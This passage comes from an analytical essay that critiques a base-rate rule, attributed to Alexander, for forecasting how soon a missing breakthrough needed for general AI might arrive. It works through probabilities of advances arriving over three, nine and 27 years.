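The historical record is weak evidence for or against the rule. Applied in 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, the rule would have given a 25% chance of a comparable advance by 1979. The next one on the list came in 2010. That doesn't refute the rule, because it also gave a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, and the list omits important work in between, including the popularisation in 1986 of backpropagation, the standard way of training networks. But the list was drawn up in hindsight and has few gaps between entries to measure, so it shows little about how often breakthroughs happen.

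The estimate also assumes that the next big advance will be the right one and that one is enough. If general intelligence instead needs two, such as abstract prediction and continual learning, and advances arrive at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of getting both within three years is under 5%. The chance within nine years is about 26%.

Alexander anticipates two other objections. The first is that the easy discoveries may already have been made. He answers that the number of researchers has grown very fast and that AI will increasingly help them, which is plausible but assumes that AI can help with the kind of idea that is missing. The second is that inventions take time to reach full use. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up, and companies now have the computers ready.

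His answer is convincing for a new architecture that learns from text or code. It is less convincing for LeCun's or Sutton and Silver's proposals, because the companies have stockpiled chips but have not gathered experience of the physical world. If gathering that experience took five years, a 25% chance of the idea within three years would become a 25% chance of its full effect within eight.

Alexander goes further and suggests that forecasters can extrapolate current progress, because companies have little reason to change course while scaling works and will try existing proposals until one works when it stops. This happened with reasoning models, which combined two known methods when pure text prediction was becoming expensive to improve. But progress resumes quickly only if somebody already has the right idea, and it did not do so in the decades when neural networks were out of favour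 and the computers they needed did not exist.

He calls his rule a useful upper bound on the wait, which is too strong, because the formula that gives a 25% chance of an advance within three years also gives a 25% chance that none comes for 27 years. The rule does show that "AGI is far away" doesn't follow from "we need a new idea".

The AAAI result can illustrate how little follows from that premise. Suppose a forecaster uses the survey's 76% as the probability that a new idea is needed, although a share of respondents is not really a probability. With Alexander's 25% chance that a needed idea arrives within three years, there is a 19% chance that the idea is needed and arrives in that time, and a 24% chance that it was never needed. The total is a 43% chance that no essential idea will be missing three years from now, before allowing for the time to develop a new idea. The forecaster should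 also accept a 19% chance that the idea will still be missing after 27 years.
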